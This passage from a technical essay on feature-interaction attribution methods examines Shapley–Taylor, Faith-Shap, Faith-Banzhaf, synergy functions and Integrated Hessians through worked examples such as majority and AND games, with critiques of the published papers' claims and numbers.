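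where the remainder R is the integral, from 0 to 1, of [(1 − x)^(ℓ−1)/(ℓ − 1)!] · g^(ℓ)(x).

The term of order j is the coefficient of xʲ in g, which is the sum of a(T) over all sets of j features. These are the Shapley–Taylor scores for sets of size j, for every j from 1 to ℓ − 1. Everything else is in the remainder, which splits into one part for each set of size ℓ:

For a set S of ℓ features, the Shapley–Taylor index of order ℓ is I_S(v) = ∫₀¹ ℓ(1 − x)^(ℓ−1) ∂_S f(x, …, x) dx, where f is the multilinear extension of v and ∂_S f is its mixed partial derivative with respect to the members of S.

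For the AND of T, this derivative is x^(t−ℓ), and the integral is 1/(t choose ℓ). The factor ℓ(1 − x)^(ℓ−1) is the probability density of the smallest of ℓ random numbers between 0 and 1, so it again describes when the first member of S arrives.

For the majority function of three features, g(x) = 3x² − 2x³. With ℓ = 2, the only term before the remainder is g′(0) = 0, so single features score zero. The remainder is the integral of (1 − x)(6 − 12x) from 0 to 1, which is 1, so each of the three pairs gets 1/3.

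A truncated Taylor series is a good approximation near the point of expansion, and the remainder is its error further away. Here the point of expansion is the input with all features absent, and the prediction to be explained is at the other end of the diagonal. The remainder can therefore be most of the output, and in the majority game it is all of it. The index uses the remainder as the scores of the largest sets, which makes the sum exact.

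### Why smaller sets use only the empty context

For a set of size s < ℓ, the axiom requires all the weight to be on the empty context. It makes the share w(s,t) zero whenever t > s. When t = n, this share equals p(s, n − s), the weight on the largest context, so that weight is zero. When t = n − 1, the share is the sum of p(s, n − s − 1) and p(s, n − s), so p(s, n − s − 1) is zero too. Continuing down to t = s + 1 shows that every non-empty context has zero weight. Since w(s,s) = 1, the empty context has a weight of 1.

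At order 2, the score of a word in a 15-word review is therefore the model's output for that word alone minus its output for an empty text. The other 14 words have no influence on it. Computing the scores of all 15 words takes only 16 runs of the model. Tsai and colleagues leave the lower orders out of their comparison of sampling methods because computing them is trivial.

The scores of the largest sets take more computation than those of smaller sets, because the exact formula uses all 2ⁿ values of v. For long texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues use integrated gradients to pick out a few influential words, then apply the formula only to those. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (2025) rewrites the index in tensor algebra and argues that the difficulty of computing it depends on the algebraic representation of the problem, not on the index itself.

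### The model with a cross term

Dhamdhere and colleagues use two examples to argue for their index over the Shapley interaction index. Their first is a model with three features that are each 1 when present and 0 when absent:

v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c · x₁x₂x₃

The expected scores are 1 for each feature and an equal share of c, or c/3, for each of the three pairs. The Shapley–Taylor index at order 2 gives these scores. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the pairs sum to 3c/2 instead of c.

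For a fairer comparison they also consider the corrected single-feature scores of Lundberg and colleagues, which subtract half of each pair's score from the Shapley values. They print the result as 1 − c/3 and object that it becomes negative when c is larger than 3. However, their own formula gives a different number. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3 and belongs to two pairs that score c/2 each, so the corrected score is

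1 + c/3 − ½(c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6.

Completeness confirms this, because three singles at 1 − c/6 and three pairs at c/2 sum to 3 + c, the model's output, whereas the printed value gives 3 + c/2. The conference version has the same error. With the right value, the score is negative only when c > 6, so the objection still holds, but for fewer models.

The corrected scores and Faith-Shap are both complete, and they give the same six scores in this model, including c/2 for each pair. The example therefore does not show a fault of incompleteness. The expectation that single features should score 1 and pairs should share c is the interaction distribution axiom applied to one model. Readers who accept the axiom will find c/2 too large, but the example gives doubters no new reason to accept it. It is better evidence against reading the uncorrected pair scores as parts of the output, since they sum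 to more than the whole cross term.

### The majority game again

Their other example is the majority of n features, where v is 1 when at least half of the features are present. With more than two features, a single feature never makes a majority, so under Shapley–Taylor all single features score zero at order 2. By symmetry and completeness, each pair then scores

1/(n choose 2) = 2/(n(n − 1)).

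In the majority game with three features, the Shapley interaction index assigns zero to every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this unexpected, because a majority forms exactly when a second feature joins the first. They conclude that majority games are "all about interaction" and that their Shapley–Taylor index reflects this.

As in the three-feature game, a pair's discrete derivative is 1 at one context size and −1 at the next larger one. These cancel under the Shapley interaction index, but Shapley–Taylor gives the smaller size 2/(n(n − 1)) more weight. The positive score therefore comes from the extra weight on the smaller contexts, and does not mean that the features reinforce each other more than they replace each other.

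Completeness doesn't determine the pair scores here either. For three features, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap are both complete at order 2, and both give each pair zero. The Shapley–Taylor score also doesn't identify a majority, as the four games with equal Shapley values show.

| Game | Shapley–Taylor: each single, each pair | n-Shapley: each single, each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
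| OR | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 |
| Majority | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| AND | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |

The Shapley–Taylor scores are the same for majority and AND. In a three-feature game where the features are interchangeable, the order-2 scores depend only on the outputs with no features, one feature and all three. Majority and AND differ only in their output with two features. This is perhaps a smaller failure than that of n-Shapley values, which are the same for majority and the additive game, since no feature has an effect alone in either majority or AND. But a user of the fraud filter would want to know whether two warning signs are enough to trigger it, and the Shapley–Taylor scores don't show this.

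Dhamdhere and colleagues also object that the Shapley interaction index gives the triple a score of −2, which they call non-intuitive. Their own index gives the triple the same score at order 3, because it equals the Möbius coefficients when ℓ = n. Completeness does not prevent scores of such strange size and only ensures that all the scores sum to 1. In the majority of eleven features, for example, the set of all eleven has a Möbius coefficient of −252, which is also its Shapley–Taylor score at full order. The only part of their comparison that concerns incompleteness is therefore the complaint that the sum over all sets diverges as n grows.

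### Too little below, too much at the top

Tsai and colleagues object that the axiom "inordinately favors the topmost interactions" and leaves too little for the lower-order ones. *InstaSHAP* also notes that the index treats lower-order effects differently from those of the largest sets. The objection has two parts, one stronger than the other.

The objection to the lower-order scores, like the case against exactness, depends on whether a single feature's score should include its part in joint effects. If the score should measure only what the feature does alone, one context is enough. Even then, that context may be unreliable, because a model trained on full reviews may respond erratically to a single word, and the index uses no other contexts to balance this.

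The complaint about the top order is harder to answer, because a pair's score at order 2 combines the pair's own coefficient with part of every larger joint effect that includes the pair, and the reader cannot separate them. The scores for two features add up to 1/3 in both the AND of three features and the majority game, although the actual output is 0 for the AND and 1 for the majority game. In Tsai and colleagues' eleven-person game, every score at order 2 is zero even though any group of two to ten people produces something.

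This also affects how real examples are interpreted. Dhamdhere and colleagues searched a hundred test examples for word pairs that interact strongly in their sentiment model. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation accounts for 0.778 of the total change in output. In a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama", the pair "A" and "crisp" accounts for 0.48, while "A" alone has almost no effect. They conclude that "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review. That may be right, but the 0.48 could also come partly from joint effects with the other words they scored. At order 3, the pair's score would be its own coefficient, which takes only four model runs to calculate.

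A similar caution applies to their model of house prices. When the predicted price was below average, single features mostly had negative scores and the influential pairs had positive ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that correlated features act as substitutes. Part of this pattern also follows from completeness. If the single scores, each measured from the average house, add up to a larger drop than the actual drop in price, the pair scores must have a positive sum.

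Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the top-order scores are "reductive", and point out that the Shapley value has the same property, since it puts every joint effect into the scores of single features. They propose raising ℓ, which separates more of the joint effects but requires more computation and a longer explanation. A 15-word review has 120 scores at order 2, 575 at order 3 and 1,940 at order 4. The next table shows the effect of raising ℓ for the majority function of five features.

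| Order ℓ | Each single | Each pair | Each triple | Each set of four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | 0 | 1/10 | none | none | none |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | none | none |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −9/5 | none |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 6 |

Once a set is smaller than ℓ, its score stays the same at all higher orders. The n-Shapley values lack this stability, as shown by the AND of four features, where a pair's score moved from 1/3 to −1/6. However, the explanations in the table do not improve gradually as the order increases. The AND of five features has the same scores as this majority game at orders 1, 2 and 3. The two games first differ at order 4, where each triple scores 1 in the majority game and 0 in the AND, and by then the explanation has 30 scores for a model with only 32 outputs.

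## Faithfulness and the Faith-Shap index

Sums of Shapley–Taylor scores can be far from the model's output for a partial input, as they are for two features in the majority game. Tsai and colleagues choose their index for faithfulness, which means that for every set of features, the scores of its subsets should add up to approximately the model's output for that set. Completeness only concerns the sum for the full set.

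### The Shapley value as a best fit

An explanation with single-feature scores can be used as an additive model, which predicts the output for a set S by adding the scores of its members to v(∅). These predictions can match all 2ⁿ values of v only if v is itself additive. Otherwise, one can look for the scores with the smallest weighted squared error:

the sum, over all sets S except ∅ and N, of μ(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of I_i over all i in S]²

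with the condition that the prediction for N is exact. The weight μ(S) states how much an error on S matters. Tsai and colleagues credit Charnes and co-authors with showing in 1988 that the best scores are the Shapley values if

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [(n choose s) · s · (n − s)].

Kernel SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, solves this regression on a sample of sets.

For "not good", the two single words have equal weights, and their scores must sum to −0.5. The model outputs −0.1 for "not" alone and 0.7 for "good" alone. These outputs sum to 0.6, so the scores must total 1.1 less. Squared error is smallest when 0.55 is subtracted from each output, which gives the Shapley values, −0.65 for "not" and 0.15 for "good".

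### Polynomials of higher degree

With scores for sets of up to ℓ features, the prediction for S becomes the sum of I_T over all subsets T of S with at most ℓ members, including a constant term I_∅. This is a polynomial of degree ℓ in the variables that code each feature as present or absent. The scores minimise

the sum, over all sets S, of μ(S) · [v(S) − the sum of I_T over all T inside S with t ≤ ℓ]².

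Tsai and colleagues call any rule of this form a Faith-Interaction index. All weights must be positive, which ensures only one minimum. The weight of ∅ or N may also be infinite, which means the prediction for that set must be exact. Infinite weights on other sets could impose more equations than the scores can satisfy.

Every such index is linear, because a least-squares solution depends linearly on the values it fits. It is also exact for games of order at most ℓ, because the Möbius coefficients reproduce such a game without error and are therefore the least-squares solution. The weights therefore affect only how the index divides the coefficients of sets with more than ℓ features, which completeness and exactness do not determine.

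### Which weights satisfy the axioms

Symmetry holds exactly when μ(S) depends only on the size of S. The dummy axiom is harder to satisfy because, in any regression, an irrelevant variable can absorb part of the model's error if it tends to occur together with relevant ones. Tsai and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if μ(S) is the probability of drawing S when each feature is included independently with its own fixed probability.

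Independence is sufficient but not necessary. For finite weights that satisfy both axioms, Tsai and colleagues find that only two numbers remain free, however many features there are. Scale the weights so that they sum to 1. The free numbers are m₁, the total weight of the sets that contain a given feature, and m₂, the total weight of the sets that contain a given pair. If M_k is the total weight of the sets that contain k given features, then M₀ = 1 and

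M_(k+1) / M_k = [m₁(m₁ − m₂) + k(m₂ − m₁²)] / [(m₁ − m₂) + k(m₂ − m₁²)].

When m₂ is larger than m₁², these are the probabilities of drawing each set in a two-step process. The first step draws a number x between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(p−1)(1 − x)^(q−1) for some positive p and q. The second step includes each feature independently with probability x. For example, m₁ = 1/2 and m₂ = 1/3 make x uniform, so every set size has the same total weight. When m₂ equals m₁², x is constant and the features are independent.

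A user can choose m₁ and m₂ to suit the application. For images, where nearly complete inputs may matter most, Tsai and colleagues suggest giving the full set ten times the weight of each set that lacks one feature, and giving each set that lacks one feature nine times the weight of each set that lacks two. With 15 features, this makes m₁ about 0.90.

No finite weighting satisfies completeness, however. The AND of all n features at ℓ = n − 1 is a counterexample. The game has 2ⁿ outputs and the explanation has only 2ⁿ − 1 scores, so some error is unavoidable. When the weighted error is minimized, the error on each set multiplied by its weight has the same size for every set and alternates in sign with set size. Every set with a finite weight therefore has some error, including N. Completeness requires infinite weight on both ∅ and N.

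As p and q shrink towards zero, the x in the two-step draw is almost always close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the weight moves to the empty set and the full set. The ratios among the remaining weights approach those of the Shapley regression. Every index in this sequence satisfies the dummy axiom, so the limiting index does too. No other weights satisfy the four axioms at every order, because at ℓ = 1 the axioms allow only the Shapley value. Comparing the regression's solution with the Shapley formula one set size at a time then determines each weight up to a common factor.

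Tsai and colleagues call the resulting index Faith-Shap. It is the only Faith-Interaction index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness.

### The formula and the shares for pairs

In terms of the Möbius coefficients, the Faith-Shap score of a set S is

I_S(v) = a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−s) · [s/(ℓ + s)] · (ℓ choose s) · the sum of [(t − 1 choose ℓ) / (t + ℓ − 1 choose ℓ + s)] · a(T) over all T that contain S and have more than ℓ members.

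For ℓ = 2, the shares follow from a short calculation. The dummy axiom lets us ignore features outside the AND, so take the AND of t features with n = t and t at least 3. By symmetry, the prediction depends only on the number k of features present. A polynomial of degree 2 that equals 0 at k = 0 and 1 at k = t has the form

k/t − c · k(t − k)

for some number c. The sets of size k have a combined weight proportional to 1/(k(t − k)), because the number of such sets cancels the binomial coefficient in μ. The actual output is 0 for every k from 1 to t − 1, so c must minimise the sum of [k/t − c · k(t − k)]² / (k(t − k)). Setting the derivative to zero cancels the denominator and leaves

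the sum, for k from 1 to t − 1, of [k/t − c · k(t − k)] = 0.

The first terms sum to (t − 1)/2, and the values of k(t − k) sum to (t − 1)t(t + 1)/6, so c = 3/(t(t + 1)). A pair's share is 2c, and a single feature's share is the prediction at k = 1:

w(2,t) = 6/(t(t + 1))

w(1,t) = −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)).

For an AND of three features, Faith-Shap assigns 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each single feature. For an AND of ten, it assigns 3/55 to each pair and −8/55 to each single feature. With t features, the pair scores sum to 3(t − 1)/(t + 1), which is always below 3. Under the n-Shapley values they sum to t/2, so Faith-Shap largely avoids the inflated pair scores of that index.

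For sets of exactly ℓ features, the score is also an average of discrete derivatives:

For a set S of the maximum interaction order ℓ, the Faith-Shap index is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives over all sets C disjoint from S:

I_S(v) = Σ_C [(2ℓ − 1)!/((ℓ − 1)!)²] · [(ℓ + c − 1)! (n − c − 1)!/(n + ℓ − 1)!] · Δ_S v(C),

where n is the number of features, c is the size of C, and Δ_S v(C) is the discrete derivative of v with respect to S at C.

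Here c is again the size of the context C. Equivalently, the score is the derivative of the multilinear extension along the diagonal, averaged over x with the Beta(ℓ, ℓ) distribution. For pairs the density is 6x(1 − x). Beta(ℓ, ℓ) is the distribution of the median of 2ℓ − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, so contexts of medium size count most. With ten features, the empty context has weight 3/55 for a pair, compared with 1/5 under Shapley–Taylor, and the contexts with four other features have a total weight of 5/33. Scores for smaller sets are not such averages in general, because Faith-Shap can give a single feature a negative share in an AND, and an average of derivatives could not.

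### Comparing the output with a straight line

The same calculation works for any game with interchangeable features and v(∅) = 0. Write v_k for the output with k features present. At order 2, each pair scores

−12/[(n − 1)n(n + 1)] · the sum, for k from 1 to n − 1, of [v_k − k · v_n/n].

The term k · v_n/n is the height at k of a straight line from 0 to the full output. A pair's score is negative if the outputs are above this line on average and positive if they are below it.

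In the majority game with three features, the output is 0 with one feature and 1 with two, while the line gives 1/3 and 2/3. The differences of −1/3 and 1/3 cancel, so each pair scores 0 and each single feature scores 1/3, as in the additive game. The differences also cancel in the majority game with any odd number n of features, because the output is as far below the line with k features as it is above the line with n − k. Faith-Shap is complete, yet it agrees here with the Shapley interaction index, whose zeros Dhamdhere and colleagues found unexpected.

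The best fit can still be a poor one. For the fraud filter that needs two of three warning signs, the Faith-Shap scores predict 1/3 with one sign and 2/3 with two, so all six partial inputs are off by 1/3. The Shapley–Taylor scores are correct for one sign but off by 2/3 for two, so their total squared error is twice that of Faith-Shap.

### Faith-Banzhaf

Tsai and colleagues get a different index when they replace completeness with Grabisch and Roubens's 2-efficiency for sets, under which merging two features adds up their scores. They require this condition only for sets of size ℓ. For three or more features, the only Faith-Interaction index that satisfies it along with linearity, symmetry and dummy is the one they call Faith-Banzhaf, which gives every set the same weight.

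Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman had already solved the underlying unweighted approximation problem for degrees 1 and 2 in 1992, and Grabisch and colleagues solved it for every degree in 2000. They showed that the best polynomial of degree ℓ is the one with the same Banzhaf interaction indices as v for all sets of up to ℓ features. For sets of exactly ℓ features, the scores equal those indices. At order 2, for the AND of t ≥ 2 features, each pair scores 1/2^(t−2), each single feature scores −(t − 2)/2^(t−1), and the constant term is (t − 1)(t − 2)/2^(t+1).

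For the AND of three features, Faith-Banzhaf gives each pair 1/2, each single feature −1/4, and a constant of 1/8. Its predictions are off by 1/8 on all eight sets, including the full set, where it predicts 7/8 instead of 1. Faith-Shap is exact on the full and empty sets and off by 1/6 on the other six. In the majority game, Faith-Banzhaf also gives each pair zero, but it gives each single feature 1/2 and predicts 5/4 instead of 1 for the full set. Someone who wants to explain a particular output will probably not accept an error on that output, even if the total error is smaller.

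### Eleven people on one task

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a game with eleven people. A group of k ≥ 2 people produces k − p · k(k − 1)/2, where p is the chance that two people fail to cooperate, and a person alone produces nothing. Tsai and colleagues argue that a person should score about 1 and a pair about −p. The table shows their results at order 2.

| Index | p = 0.1: each single, each pair | p = 0.2: each single, each pair |
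|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95, −0.091 | 0.95, −0.191 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5, 0 | 0, −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51, −0.113 | 0.009, −0.213 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08, −0.113 | 1.08, −0.213 |

The straight-line formula reproduces the first entry. With p = 0.1, the eleven people together produce 5.5, so the line is k/2 for k people. Its values for one to ten people sum to 27.5, while the actual outputs for these sizes sum to 37.5, a difference of 10. Each pair therefore scores −12 · 10/1,320 = −0.0909. By completeness, the eleven singles must sum to 5.5 + 55 · 0.0909 = 10.5, so each scores 0.9545.

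The game would be exactly quadratic if a lone person produced 1 instead of 0. The expected scores of 1 and −p are the coefficients of that quadratic, so the example tests whether an index's scores stay close to them despite one exceptional group size. A least-squares fit over all sets is well suited to this, but Faith-Shap then predicts 0.95 for a lone person, who actually produces 0. Shapley–Taylor is exact for lone people but wrong for nearly all other groups. With p = 0.2, a group of five produces 3, while Faith-Shap predicts 2.86 and Shapley–Taylor predicts 0. The example supports Faith-Shap strongly if the reader cares about groups, but only weakly if the reader wants to know what one person achieves alone.

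Their second example has increasing returns. Eleven family members can each build a wind turbine that earns 3 units. Building k turbines costs k + 2 ln(k + 1), except that a single turbine costs nothing because the family already owns one. From the third turbine on, each adds more profit than the one before. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07 and Faith-Banzhaf 0.09, while Shapley–Taylor gives −0.29 and the Shapley interaction index −0.12. According to the paper's text, only the two Banzhaf indices detect the positive interaction, but Faith-Shap's value in the paper's table is also positive.

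### Computing the scores

To avoid running the model on all 2ⁿ sets, Tsai and colleagues draw sets at random with probabilities proportional to μ and fit the regression to the sample, while keeping the predictions for ∅ and N exact. If most Möbius coefficients are zero, a penalty on large scores (the lasso) further reduces the number of model runs needed.

Experiments published in 2023 compared how many model runs three indices needed before the mean squared error of their pair scores fell below 0.001. For a BERT language model that classifies film reviews, tested on 50 reviews of 15 words each, Faith-Shap needed 887 runs on average, Shapley–Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. For a model with 17 features that predicts the success of bank marketing calls, the numbers were 894, 7,368 and 10,422.

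Tsai and colleagues used penalised regression for Faith-Shap and random feature orders for the other two indices, so the comparison mixes the choice of index with the choice of estimator and does not show that Faith-Shap is inherently easier to estimate. They also used the same error limit for all three indices, although the indices' pair scores can differ in size. A mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 per pair.

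In the explanation of a review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" scores −0.163 and "forgot" −0.254, but the pair scores 0.818. In another review, "headache" scores −0.205, "instead" −0.321 and the pair 0.252. The pair's score is positive there because the two words overlap and their separate scores overstate their combined negative effect, not because the phrase is favourable. The pair "only good" scores −0.375 in the main text and −0.243 in the appendix, with the same stated settings, so the exact numbers need some caution.

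The more recent *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes the scores exactly. It splits the closed formula into the Möbius coefficients and a correction for sets larger than ℓ. Because the correction depends only on the sizes of S and T, the algorithm can process the features one at a time and keep two running counts, instead of storing a separate number for every pair of sets. It represents this calculation as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays that stands for one very large array.

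On six data sets with 8 to 20 features, Kim and Lee's method ran up to 280 times faster than a baseline implementation and up to 85 times faster than the exact mode of the SHAP-IQ software, and it used up to 290 times less memory. With 20 features it finished in under ten seconds, while the competing methods failed. The main improvement is in memory. Kim and Lee say existing software builds a table of 4ⁿ entries, about a trillion for 20 features. Their guaranteed running time grows as ℓ²n³ · 2ⁿ, compared with n^ℓ · 2ⁿ before. At ℓ = 2 this guarantee is no better than the old one, though they call it conservative. The algorithm also needs every value of v as input. For 20 features, this means running the model on more than a million inputs, which for a large model can take far longer than the calculation itself.

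### Whether faithfulness is one more axiom

Tsai and colleagues present faithfulness as an alternative to the extra axioms of earlier indices, which they call "possibly stringent" in the abstract of their journal version. But faithfulness serves the same logical purpose as the interaction distribution axiom, because it selects one index from the many that the other four axioms allow. Kim and Lee call it the faithfulness axiom.

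The condition also does not follow from the Shapley value. At order 1, the best additive fit, the average over random orders and the equal division of each Möbius coefficient all give the same scores. At order 2 they no longer agree. Extending the average over random orders can lead to Shapley–Taylor, while extending the best fit leads to Faith-Shap. Accepting the Shapley value because of its four axioms gives no reason to prefer one extension over the other.

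Faithfulness does give the scores a clear use. A reader can add them up to predict the output for a partial input and then run the model to check the prediction. This makes faithfulness easier to assess than a condition that only prescribes scores for ANDs. But a lower weighted error is not independent evidence for Faith-Shap over other complete indices, because Faith-Shap minimises that error by definition.

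### Where the weights come from

A second objection is that Faith-Shap takes its weights from the Shapley value without a separate argument that they suit pairs and triples. The proof by Tsai and colleagues for finite weights gives this objection some support, because it derives the form of the weights at order 1 and then applies them to higher orders, assuming that one weighting serves all orders.

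With three features and ℓ = 2, this assumption does real work. Suppose that the full and empty sets have infinite weight, each single feature has weight μ₁ and each pair has weight μ₂. The ANDs of one or two features fit exactly, and the AND of three has no dummy, so all four axioms hold for any positive μ₁ and μ₂. In the AND of three, each single feature then scores

−μ₂ / [3(μ₁ + μ₂)],

which can be any number between −1/3 and 0. Equal weights give the Faith-Shap score of −1/6. As μ₂ approaches zero, the score approaches the Shapley–Taylor score of 0.

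The objection is much weaker with four features. The fourth feature is a dummy in the AND of the other three, and at order 2 it scores zero only if the weights for sets of one, two and three features are in the ratio 2:1:2. These are the Shapley weights, and this derivation doesn't use order 1. The same calculation for five features also gives the Shapley weights. In both cases, a complete best fit with different weights must violate symmetry or the dummy axiom.

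The weights can still poorly match what a user cares about. With 15 words, the regression gives any one-word text 1,716 times as much weight as any seven-word text. Texts with exactly one word present or one word missing receive about a third of the total finite weight. Errors on single words, where the model may be least reliable, therefore affect the fit more than errors on any individual text of medium length. A user who wants all partial inputs to count equally would need Faith-Banzhaf, which does not satisfy completeness.

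### Negative scores in an AND

The last objection concerns the signs of the scores. At order 2, Faith-Shap gives each feature in an AND of three or more features a negative score, which offsets the excess in the pair scores and improves the fit. The result can look strange. For an AND of ten features, the predicted output is −0.27 when three features are present and 0.65 when nine are, while the actual output is 0 in both cases.

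The factor (−1)^(ℓ−s) in the formula flips the sign of the share that a set of size s receives from sets larger than ℓ each time the order ℓ increases by one, as the AND of four features shows.

| Order ℓ | Each single | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none | none | none |
| 2 | −1/5 | 3/10 | none | none |
| 3 | 1/20 | −1/5 | 1/2 | none |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

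For the same model and input, a single feature's score goes from positive to negative, back to positive and then to zero. This is consistent with the purpose of the index, since each row is the best fit for its degree, and the coefficients of a fitted polynomial usually change when its degree rises. But the sign of one score alone doesn't show whether the feature helps or hurts. This objection is serious for someone who plans to list only the top few features or pairs, but matters much less for someone who uses the whole set of scores to predict partial inputs.

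## Pure interactions when features are continuous

All the indices so far use only the outputs v(S), in which every feature has either its actual value or its baseline value. But features such as age, floor area or the brightness of a pixel can also take values in between. For example, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the models x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ each output 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. They therefore have the same value function, the AND of two features, and get the same scores. At the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), however, x₁x₂ outputs 1/4 and x₁²x₂ outputs 1/8. A method that uses intermediate outputs can distinguish the two models, for instance by giving feature 1 more credit in x₁²x₂.

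### Synergy functions

*Distributing Synergy Functions*, by Daniel Lundstrom and Meisam Razaviyayn, extends the Möbius coefficients to such models. Write x_S for the hybrid input with all features outside S at their baselines. The synergy function of S is its Möbius coefficient, read as a function of the input x:

f_S(x) = the sum, over all subsets L of S, of (−1)^(s−l) f(x_L)

For one fixed input, the synergy function of a set S gives the number a(S). As x varies, it also shows how the joint effect of the features in S changes. With the baseline (0, 0), for example, the model 5 + x₁² + sin x₂ + 3x₁x₂² has the synergy functions 5 for the empty set, x₁² for feature 1, sin x₂ for feature 2 and 3x₁x₂² for the pair.

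A pure interaction of S is a function that depends on every feature in S and on no others, and that equals zero whenever any feature in S is at its baseline. Every model can be written in exactly one way as a sum of pure interactions of different sets, and these are its synergy functions. This is because the alternating sum for S is zero for a pure interaction of any other set T. If T has a feature outside S, that feature is at its baseline in every hybrid input in the sum, so every term is zero. If T is a proper subset of S, some feature of S has no effect on the interaction, so the terms with and without it cancel. The alternating sum for S therefore removes every part of the model except its pure interaction of S.

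### Why the decomposition is unique

The same functions also follow from four axioms on a rule that scores every non-empty set of features S. The first two are completeness and the dummy axiom, both applied to f itself. The third is the baseline test, under which S scores zero if varying its features never changes the output while all other features stay at their baselines. The fourth is a weak form of linearity, under which adding a model where S scores zero to another model leaves the score of S unchanged.

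The only such rule gives each set S the score f_S(x). To prove this, let h be the model that sets all features outside S to their baselines and then runs f. The difference f − h is zero whenever the features outside S are at their baselines, so S scores zero in f − h by the baseline test. By linearity, S therefore has the same score in f as in h. Only subsets of S can have nonzero scores in h, because h does not depend on the other features, and by completeness these scores sum to f(x_S) − f(x′). This determines the score of every single feature, then of every pair, and so on, just as the equations for the Möbius coefficients did.

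The theorem doesn't require symmetry, full linearity or a continuous model. It depends mainly on the baseline test, which measures an interaction only where every other feature is absent, so the pair {1, 2} scores zero in x₁x₂x₃. Anyone who thinks features 1 and 2 interact in that function when feature 3 is present will reject the test.

The theorem also implies that intermediate outputs can affect the scores only when a synergy belongs to a set too large to have its own score. When every set has a score, the pair must get 1 in both x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1), so no method that meets the conditions can distinguish the two functions there. When a set is too large to have a score, the theorem fixes the value of its synergy but does not determine how to divide it among smaller sets.

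### Dividing a synergy

If an index of order ℓ satisfies full linearity, its scores on pure interactions determine all its other scores. The dummy axiom allows nonzero scores only for subsets of the interacting set. *Distributing Synergy Functions* also extends the baseline test to limited orders by requiring that a synergy of at most ℓ features be assigned entirely to its own set, which is the continuous-feature version of exactness. The index is then determined by how it distributes synergies of more than ℓ features. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, divides each one equally among its subsets of size ℓ.

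Indices based only on v divide every synergy of t features in the same proportions, which are the shares w(s,t). A gradient-based rule can use the synergy's shape instead. The best-known one for single features is integrated gradients:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · the integral, from t = 0 to 1, of ∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + t(x − x′)

Integrated Gradients moves all features together along the straight line from baseline to input and credits each feature with the change in output due to its own movement. It applies the Aumann–Shapley method, an older rule for sharing costs, to models. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the derivatives along the line are 2t² for feature 1 and t² for feature 2. Integrating them from t = 0 to t = 1 gives attributions of 2/3 and 1/3, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2.

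The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and completeness when these axioms refer to the whole model f. Symmetry doesn't force equal scores in x₁²x₂, because swapping the features changes the model. So Shapley's axioms no longer single out one rule, even at ℓ = 1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that the original uniqueness argument for integrated gradients relied on the claim that only path methods, which integrate along some curve, can satisfy its axioms. That argument has counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives replacements with further axioms. One of these axioms forbids negative scores when moving features towards the input never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy it along with linearity, completeness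 and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never turn back, at least for smooth models that have local power series. The Shapley value averages over n! paths along the edges of the box between baseline and input, while integrated gradients uses only the diagonal.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* describes a complete method as multiplying a synergy's value by fractions that sum to 1. This description is too narrow for gradient-based methods. The pure interaction x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂² equals zero at (1, 1), so multiplying its value by any fractions would give both features a score of zero, but integrated gradients gives 1/3 to feature 1 and −1/3 to feature 2.

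### Integrated Hessians

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends integrated gradients to pairs of features by applying the method to its own output. The attribution of feature i, IG_i, is a function of the input x, so it can be explained in the same way as the original model. Integrated Hessians defines the interaction Γ_ij as the attribution of feature j when integrated gradients is applied to IG_i.

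The formula takes two steps. Differentiating IG_i with respect to x_j brings out a factor α, because x_j enters the inner integral multiplied by α. Integrating the result along the line from baseline to input then scales x_i − x′_i by a second variable, β. For two different features,

Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · the integral, over α and β from 0 to 1, of αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j at x′ + αβ(x − x′)

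For i = j, the factor x_i − x′_i in front of IG_i also has a derivative, which adds a first-order term:

Γ_ii(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · the integral of ∂f/∂x_i + (x_i − x′_i)² · the integral of αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i²

with the same limits and the same evaluation point. Γ_ii is the score of the single feature i, and the pair's full score is Γ_ij + Γ_ji = 2Γ_ij.

Integrated Hessians weights points along the diagonal unevenly because the product αβ is more often small than large. The mixed derivative at a fraction z of the way to the input has a weight proportional to −z ln z, which is largest at z ≈ 0.37. The Shapley interaction index instead weights every point on the diagonal of the multilinear extension equally, and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses this form to compute the index exactly by polynomial interpolation. Applying Integrated Hessians to the multilinear extension gives the serial Shapley value.

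Janizek and colleagues show that their scores have these properties:

- Interaction completeness: all the Γ_ij, including those with i = j, sum to f(x) − f(x′).
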